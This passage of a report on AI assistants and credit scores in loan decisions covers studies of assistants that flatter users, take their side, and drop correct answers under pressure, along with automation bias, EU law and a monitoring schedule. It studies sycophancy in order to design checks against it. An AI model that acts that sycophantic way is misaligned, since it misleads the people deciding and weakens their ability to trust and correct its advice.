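The information the AI supplied probably matters most. Conlon and Schwardmann's assistant gave about 16 arguments in favour of a person's leaning for every ten against it, but someone who had thought of none of those ten still learns something. Decisions also converged more when the assistant gave more facts and more opposing arguments, while the length of the chat made no detectable difference. In the 2-4-6 task, by contrast, an example that fits a person's narrow guess gives them no information that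 could correct the guess.

People may also be able to correct for flattery when they can recognize it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users who expect an assistant to take their side discount its support. Consistent with this, decisions converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users. Batista and Griffiths' participants, by contrast, had no easy way to tell that the examples were one-sided.

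The studies also used different comparison groups. Batista and Griffiths found that an ordinary chatbot was much worse than random examples, but nobody in their study worked without an AI. Conlon and Schwardmann found that a sycophantic assistant was better than none, and a less sycophantic one might be better still. The danger for an officer is greatest when she asks an assistant to search for cases that fit her suspicion, and smaller when she asks it to discuss a decision.

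The ordinary assistant raised people's confidence in both experiments but improved their accuracy in only one, so feeling surer after a chat is a poor sign that the chat helped. Batista and Griffiths report that, in 2025 research by Rathje and colleagues, brief conversations with a sycophantic AI made people more certain and more extreme in their views, and made them rate themselves as more intelligent and more often "better than average". The last of these effects resembles overplacement, though a higher self-rating is an error only if it is inaccurate. Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect on attitudes in that research, so the danger seems to come mainly from assistants that are more sycophantic than usual.

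#### Popular assistants and accurate ones

The lender can't choose a good assistant by asking officers which one they like. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how well one model kept to correct answers when a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong ones. The model was right 81.9% of the time when instructed to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% without special instructions, and 8.7% when instructed to be strongly sycophantic.

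They then had 200 people discuss policy questions such as a four-day working week, and another 198 get feedback on emails they had written. People found the version told to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the version without special instructions. It didn't change their opinions more often, but it was more likely to make them less confident. For policy questions, nobody can say whether being less confident was an improvement. An officer who is too sure of her forecasts might benefit from such an assistant even if she doesn't enjoy using it. The lender can include the instruction in the assistant's settings so that officers don't have to choose it themselves.

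### Facts change minds

In 2024 Costello and colleagues found that short dialogues with an AI greatly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories they had named themselves. People might have changed their minds because they trusted the AI as a neutral source, found it friendly, or gave in to its long answers.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed these ingredients one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. They told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and told others that they were in a debate. They also halved the length of the AI's answers, and had it inform people instead of persuading them. The effect persisted after each of these changes, and even when a single message that addressed the person's reasons replaced the whole dialogue. Only telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments weakened the effect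 substantially.

This fits the finding that decisions converged more when an assistant gave more facts. It also suggests that a short exchange can be enough. An officer can write down her reasons for a decision and ask the assistant for the evidence against each one, with the document and page where she can check it.

The experiments mostly concerned beliefs that a great deal of published evidence contradicts, so people who changed their minds were usually right to do so. A loan officer can't assume she is right to change her mind about a loan, because an assistant told to argue against her will do so whether she is right or wrong. A false statement about an applicant's income may also sound as convincing as a true one.

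### Asking "could you be wrong?"

*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) proposes asking an AI assistant "could you be wrong?" after it answers. For example, Hills asked ChatGPT about the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people choose less often or less happily when they have more options. It explained the effect and how to avoid it, but didn't mention that an analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect of almost zero. It raised the controversy when Hills asked whether it could be wrong. In another test, it matched "Sara" with words about home and "John" with words about work. When asked the same question, it pointed out that it had followed stereotypes.

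The idea comes from research on people. Herzog and Hertwig asked participants to estimate something, consider how the estimate might be wrong and then estimate again. According to Hills, combining the two estimates improved accuracy about ten times as much as simply asking people for a second estimate.

Hills demonstrated the question on AI assistants but didn't test whether it improved anybody's decisions. He ran each example more than ten times with similar results, but he chose cases where the first answer had a known flaw. A model that gives up correct answers under pressure might also cast doubt on a good answer when an officer questions it. The officer should treat the reply as a list of things to check, not as a verdict. To find out whether the question helps, the lender can try it on old cases with known answers and count how often the assistant's answer changes from wrong to right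 and from right to wrong.

### A protocol for consulting an assistant

An officer assessing a mortgage could work like this:

1. **Record her own view first.** Before opening the assistant, she writes down the chance of repayment, her provisional decision and the main reason for it.
2. **Ask neutrally.** She starts a new conversation and doesn't reveal her view. "How likely is this applicant to repay, and what are you basing that on?" is better than "This one looks risky, doesn't it?"
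3. **Ask for the base rate.** She has the assistant name the group of loans it used, and checks the figure against the lender's records.
4. **Ask for both cases.** She requests the strongest evidence for approval and the strongest evidence for denial, each with its place in the file. Then she asks "could you be wrong?"
5. **Check the facts that matter.** If a fact could change the decision, she looks at the document herself.
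6. **Decide, and record the change.** She writes down a final probability and what moved her, next to her first estimate and the assistant's.

Xiao and Yu found that a wrong suggestion from the user can skew a model's search, so neutral wording matters. By asking for both cases at once, she doesn't reveal which side she is on. If she is investigating possible fraud, she should also have the lender's software draw some files at random, so that neither she nor the assistant chooses all the evidence.

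Recording her own forecast first makes it more useful. If the lender averages the two forecasts for every loan, the Brier score of the average is exactly:

(officer's score + assistant's score) / 2 − (average squared gap between their forecasts) / 4

Suppose the officer scores 0.200 and the assistant 0.190. If their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, the average of their forecasts scores 0.195 − 0.010 = 0.185, which is better than either alone. If she has seen the assistant's forecast and moved towards it, so that the forecasts typically differ by only 10 points, the average scores 0.1925 even if her own score stays the same, and this is worse than the assistant's score alone.

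#### Scoring the results

The lender should let officers use the assistant on a random half of the files. Otherwise it will have the same gap in its evidence as Schoenegger and colleagues, who couldn't compare their assistants with having none. Once enough loans have an outcome, the scores might look like this:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Officers on files without the assistant | 0.201 |
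| Officers before consulting it | 0.200 |
| Assistant alone | 0.190 |
| Officers after consulting it | 0.196 |
| Average of the officers' first forecasts and the assistant's | 0.185 |

Consulting the assistant helped a little here, but the officers gave its forecasts too little weight, and the lender would do better to use the simple average. If the assistant alone had scored best, the officers would have been adding more error than information. For forecasts like these, the lender needs about 1,300 loans to clearly distinguish a 0.01 difference between officers and assistant from chance, so it should pool the results of many officers.

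The scores cover only granted loans, so the lender also needs gold-standard cases to find out whether the assistant leads officers to turn away good applicants. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, because the 2025 scores would have been a poor guide to what late-2026 models can do.

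## Keeping people and model from reinforcing each other's errors

A lender that shows its officers a score for each application usually expects them to catch the score's mistakes. Automation bias is one reason they may not, and it leads to two kinds of error. An officer makes an error of commission if she approves a loan because the score is high, despite having obviously forged payslips in front of her. She makes an error of omission if she never looks at the payslips because the fraud software raised no alarm.

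Both errors are more likely when the problem is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, and the software flags 80% of the fraudulent ones and 10% of the honest ones. It flags 80 fraudulent applications and 990 honest ones, so only about 7% of flagged applications are fraudulent. An officer who neglects the base rate will treat a flag as near-proof of fraud and turn away honest people. The other 20 fraudulent applications are among the 8,930 unflagged ones, or about one in 450. An officer who checks unflagged applications will almost never find fraud, and will probably stop checking.

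### Advice that agrees with a first impression

An officer can also accept wrong advice because it matches what she already thought. This is closer to confirmation bias, because she would have made the mistake anyway. The advice makes her more confident and gives her less reason to look further.

In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and then heard an AI recommend one. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% when it agreed. Their confidence rose after agreement and hardly moved after contradiction, though by then many had switched to a different diagnosis. The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct, so the experiment can't show how often people were wrong to switch or to stay. The paper cites a study of pathologists that gives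 clearer evidence of harm. When an AI's estimate of the amount of tumour in a sample matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake, which the researchers called "false confirmation".

A lender can separate the two problems only if officers record a decision before they see the score. Suppose they do this for 400 applications, and a panel later establishes the right decisions.

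| Before officers see the score | Applications | What officers do next | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer and score both right | 280 | Keep their decision | 280 |
| Officer right, score wrong | 40 | Switch to the score's answer in 12 | 28 |
| Officer wrong, score right | 60 | Switch to the score's answer in 24 | 24 |
| Officer and score both wrong | 20 | Keep their decision | 0 |

The 12 harmful switches are errors of commission. In 36 cases, officers ignored good advice. False confirmation can occur in the last row, where nobody changes anything, so a lender that counts only overrides would miss it. Overall, the officers judge 332 applications correctly, or 83%. They would have judged 80% correctly without the score, and the score alone would have been correct for 85%.

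### How rare cases distort reliance

Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) kept this kind of record for 46 people in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. Participants read lists of symptoms and decided whether each patient had a cold, flu or dengue fever. The researchers told them that colds were very common and that dengue was very rare in Europe. After each decision, participants saw advice from an AI and could change their answer. For 60 patients, the advice came from a model trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and for another 60 it came from one trained mostly on dengue cases.

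| | Model with balanced training data | Model trained mostly on dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice taken, when people were wrong at first | 55% | 12% |
| Bad advice resisted, when people were right at first | 58% | 75% |

People apparently noticed that something was wrong with the skewed model and rejected nearly all its advice, including the correct advice, but it still influenced them. The skew doubled the odds of choosing dengue over a cold after advice. As the task went on, people also chose dengue more often even before they saw the advice, whereas with the balanced model they chose it less often. An officer can therefore absorb a system's bias even while distrusting the system.

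The exact percentages probably won't carry over to a lender. The researchers made half of the advice wrong so that they had enough mistakes to study, and they decided to look at changes over time only after registering their plan.

### Errors that outlast the system

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making a system's mistakes after they stop using it. They invented a disease and showed people pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. For half the participants, mostly dark cells meant the patient was ill, and for the other half, mostly light cells did. The task was easy, and everyone had to pass a practice round first. A supposed AI labelled each sample "positive" or "negative". It was right about every type of sample except those with 40% dark cells, which it always got wrong.

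In the first experiment, 169 students judged 60 samples. Students with the AI misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten samples it got wrong, compared with 0.7 for students without it.

The second experiment, with 199 people, added 25 samples that everyone judged without help. While the AI was on, people who had it misjudged 35% of the samples it got wrong, compared with 6% for people who never had it. After it was switched off, the figures were 18% and 5%. The error also spread to new cases. Five samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 of these in the direction of its mistake, compared with 2.2 for the others.

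In the third experiment, 197 people judged one set of samples with the AI and another without it. Those who started with the AI misjudged 37% of the critical samples with it and then 33% without it. Those who started alone misjudged 7%, then 37% with the AI, so doing the task well alone first did not protect them. Four-fifths of participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

#### Do warnings help?

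In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute ran three more experiments with the same task, involving 616 people in all. In the first, they told some people that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. In the other two, they used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The percentages below cover only the type of sample that the AI always got wrong.

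| Experiment | What people read | Errors with the AI on | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The "20% wrong" group did best in the first experiment, but its advantage over the "80% correct" group could be due to chance. It reliably outperformed only the group given no figure, and only in the second half of the period with the AI. The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment. In the third, it made little difference while the AI was on, and warned people made eight times as many errors as people working alone.

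Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning still stopped people from inheriting the AI's bias. After the AI was turned off, the unwarned group did reliably worse than the group that had never used it, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably from each other, so the evidence for this benefit is weaker than the conclusion suggests.

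In the first experiment, people given no accuracy figure guessed that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. This was closer to the truth (17%) than the other groups' guesses, yet they followed its mistakes the most. This suggests that a warning isn't enough, because people can know roughly how often an AI fails and still not act on it. A lender should therefore tell officers which kinds of application the score tends to fail on, such as those from new restaurants, as well as its overall error rate.

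### Comparing the remedies

A remedy can make officers resist bad advice and still lower their accuracy. Suppose a stern warning halves every kind of switching in the example of the 400 applications. Harmful switches fall from 12 to 6, but helpful ones fall from 24 to 12, so officers are right about 326 applications instead of 332. The lender has to count both kinds of switch to tell whether a remedy works.

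In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of making people think before accepting AI advice. The 199 participants had to make their own decision first, wait for the advice to appear, or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. However, people still followed some wrong advice, they disliked the designs that worked best, and the benefit was larger for those who enjoy thinking hard. In *What's the Difference?* and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, everyone decided before seeing the AI's advice, and many still followed it.

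Deciding first requires a full reading of every file, which takes up much of the time the score was meant to save. Barot (2024), in *Believing or doubting*, an article for the French data protection authority's research lab, adds that people may be reluctant to abandon a decision they have already made. Even so, deciding first is probably the best choice for important loans, because it also gives the lender the records it needs to measure reliance on the score.

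Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds to decide instead of 10. Managers who expect officers to clear more files because they have a score may be taking away the time officers need to question it.

Vicente and Matute report mixed results from giving people an explanation of how the system reached its answer. In some studies, explanations made people rely more on wrong advice. A review that pooled many experiments found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Explanations also take time to read.

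**Displayed uncertainty.** A score can be shown with the probability that it is right. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues asked people to predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Showing the AI's confidence helped people trust it more when it was more likely to be right, but did not make their final predictions more accurate. The researchers suggest that, to improve accuracy, people also need to know something the AI doesn't. Reading the probabilities takes officers almost no time, but will mislead them if the probabilities are poorly calibrated for some types of applicant.

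Hammaad Adam and colleagues studied responses to mental health emergencies. Experts and non-experts both made unbiased decisions without AI advice, but biased advice to call the police swayed them. When the system only flagged a risk of violence and people chose the response themselves, their decisions stayed unbiased.

#### Making it as easy to disagree as to agree

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' reports on their greenhouse gas emissions. Half had to enter the right figure whenever they called one wrong, and the others only had to click. Those who had to enter a figure made fewer corrections. They let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy hardly changed (68%, against 66%).

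Many organisations ask for a written reason only when someone overrides the system, which also makes it easier to agree than to disagree. The lender could ask for a one-line reason in both cases.

Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Attitudes towards AI mattered more. Sceptical participants were more accurate because they caught more of its mistakes, although they also rejected more correct figures. The kind of mistake mattered most. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Being careful doesn't make up for not knowing the subject, so the lender needs reviewers who know why a loan is risky.

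### Loops through the world

A system's mistakes can also affect what data people collect. A well-known example is software that uses police records to predict where crime will happen. Police patrol the places where they have already recorded crime and so record more crime there, which seems to confirm the prediction. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this with drug crime records from Oakland, California. In the simulation, the software sent police mainly to poorer and largely non-white neighbourhoods, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city.

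Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with the same amount of crime. By chance, the records start with 55 crimes in North and 45 in South. The software sends all 100 patrols to the district with more recorded crime, and each patrol records one crime.

| | Patrols in North | Patrols in South | Total recorded in North | Total recorded in South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
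| Start | – | – | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| After round 1 | 100 | 0 | 155 | 45 | 78% |
| After round 2 | 100 | 0 | 255 | 45 | 85% |

After two rounds, a chance difference looks like strong evidence that North is dangerous. Since no patrols go to South, nothing can correct the mistake. If the police instead divided patrols in proportion to recorded crime, North would get 55 patrols and account for 55% of newly recorded crimes in every round, so the error would persist without growing.

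Now suppose the police assign 10 of the 100 patrols at random. On average, five go to each district, so North gets 95 patrols in total and South gets 5. The new records are still lopsided, at 95 crimes to 5, but the police can correct them by dividing by each district's share of patrols:

North: 95 / 0.95 = 100

South: 5 / 0.05 = 100

The corrected figures show that the districts are equal. This calculation is possible only because South had some chance of a patrol. With real crime, five patrols would give a very unreliable figure, so the police would need to combine many rounds. Random patrols also don't correct any bias in whom officers stop once they arrive.

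#### Random checks at a lender

The same loop can develop when a lender checks payslips mainly from employers where it has already found fraud. The lender can break it by picking a small share of files at random, perhaps 2%, for a full check by an officer who can't see the score or any flags. With 10,000 applications a year, that is 200 files, or 100 hours of work if each check takes half an hour.

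These files show how common fraud is across all applications and how well officers judge without the system. They also supply the next model with labels that the current model has not influenced.

Random checks also measure errors of omission. If officers check 300 randomly chosen unflagged files and find no fraud, the lender can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged files are fraudulent, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. To rule out the 0.2% rate in the earlier example with the same confidence, officers would need to check about 1,500 files and find no fraud.

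A file check can't show whether denied applicants would have repaid (the selective labels problem), so the lender still needs to make a few experimental loans to find out.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has the strictest rules for uses of AI it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, these include credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. The Act also bans predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, though the ban doesn't by itself cover software that predicts where crime will happen.

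The high-risk rules don't apply to lenders yet. They are due to apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline updated October 2026). The original date for credit scoring was 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. Parliament approved the changes in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026, press release), and the Council gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

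The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must make it possible for overseers to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and interpret its output
- stay aware of automation bias, which the text mentions by name
- ignore, override or reverse the output
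- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of a deployer, such as a lender. The lender must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months in most cases, and tell applicants that it is using the system. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in existing financial law.

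*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the lender sets the loan officers' targets and the time they have for each file. The Act also doesn't define how well an overseer must perform. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention, whom they should alert and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

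#### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already limits decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing credit. A lender can make them only if they are necessary for a contract, another law authorises them or the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

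A lender can't escape these limits just by having an employee sign off on the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold scores to banks, whose employees formally decided whether to lend. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on the score. Barot explains that the employees' involvement wasn't meaningful because in practice they followed the score. A lender whose officers almost never depart from the score should ask whether those officers are really deciding. It shouldn't set a quota for overrides, though, because officers could meet it by rejecting good advice.

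### Do human overseers reduce discrimination?

The evidence so far is discouraging. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but participants' own prejudices still affected them.

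Human overseers can make discrimination worse. Barot describes a 2019 study by Green and colleagues, who showed people an algorithm's estimate of the risk that defendants would reoffend and asked them to make their own. The participants were less accurate than the algorithm and couldn't judge how well they or the algorithm had done. Their bias against some kinds of defendant also amplified the algorithm's own bias.

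Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, ran four experiments in which 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and picked the character traits that seemed to fit, first alone and then with recommendations they believed came from an AI. When the recommendations followed gender stereotypes, people's choices became more stereotyped. When the recommendations went against stereotypes, the bias disappeared and even reversed, though these recommendations had less influence. Choosing traits for a stranger has no consequences, unlike denying a loan, but the result fits the evidence from bankers that people move towards the system's bias, whatever its direction.

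A lender should therefore correct the system before relying on anyone to supervise it. The lender should also check approval rates and errors by group in the final decisions, because loan officers can still decide unfairly when the scores they use are fair.

### A monitoring schedule

These intervals are a reasonable starting point for a lender that handles thousands of applications a month, not a tested standard.

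| When | What to do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every application | Log the officer's first decision and probability, the score and model version, the final decision and reason, the time spent, and whether the file belongs to the random share | Who changed whose mind, and which decisions are safe to use as labels |
| Every month | Compare overrides, time per file and approval rates by officer and by group | Officers who have stopped checking, or sudden changes in the system |
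| Every quarter | Show officers 50 wrong scores among real ones, and review the random checks | Errors of commission and omission |
| Every six months | Have officers judge gold-standard files without the system, including types of file it gets wrong | Inherited errors, and loss of skill |
| Every year, and before any model change | Compare officers alone, the model alone and both together, and redraw everyone's calibration curves by group | Whether the arrangement is still better than the alternatives |

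The lender should tell officers that some scores will be deliberately wrong, but not which ones, and must correct those scores before any decision reaches an applicant. Gold-standard and random files provide the right answers soonest. Repayment results take longer, so the yearly review should also include older loans whose outcomes are now known.

The lender should decide in advance what will halt use, because the people who chose the system will find reasons to excuse a bad result. It should stop using the score for the affected loans if:

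- officers accept far more wrong scores than usual. If they normally accept 10 of the 50, chance would produce 18 or more less than once in 100 quarters.
- random checks find more missed fraud, or more wrongly denied applicants, than the limit it set beforehand.
- officers make worse decisions with the score than without it.
- a group's error rate rises by more than chance can explain.
- the applicants, the loans or the input data have changed so much that the old tests no longer apply.
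- the logs are missing or incomplete, so that nobody can tell whether any of this has happened.

Each trigger needs a named person with the authority to act on it, and the lender needs enough trained officers to handle applications while the system is off. Switching the system off won't immediately restore the officers' independent judgement, because people can keep making a system's mistakes after they stop using it. The lender should retest the officers on the kinds of file the old system got wrong before using their new decisions to train a replacement.
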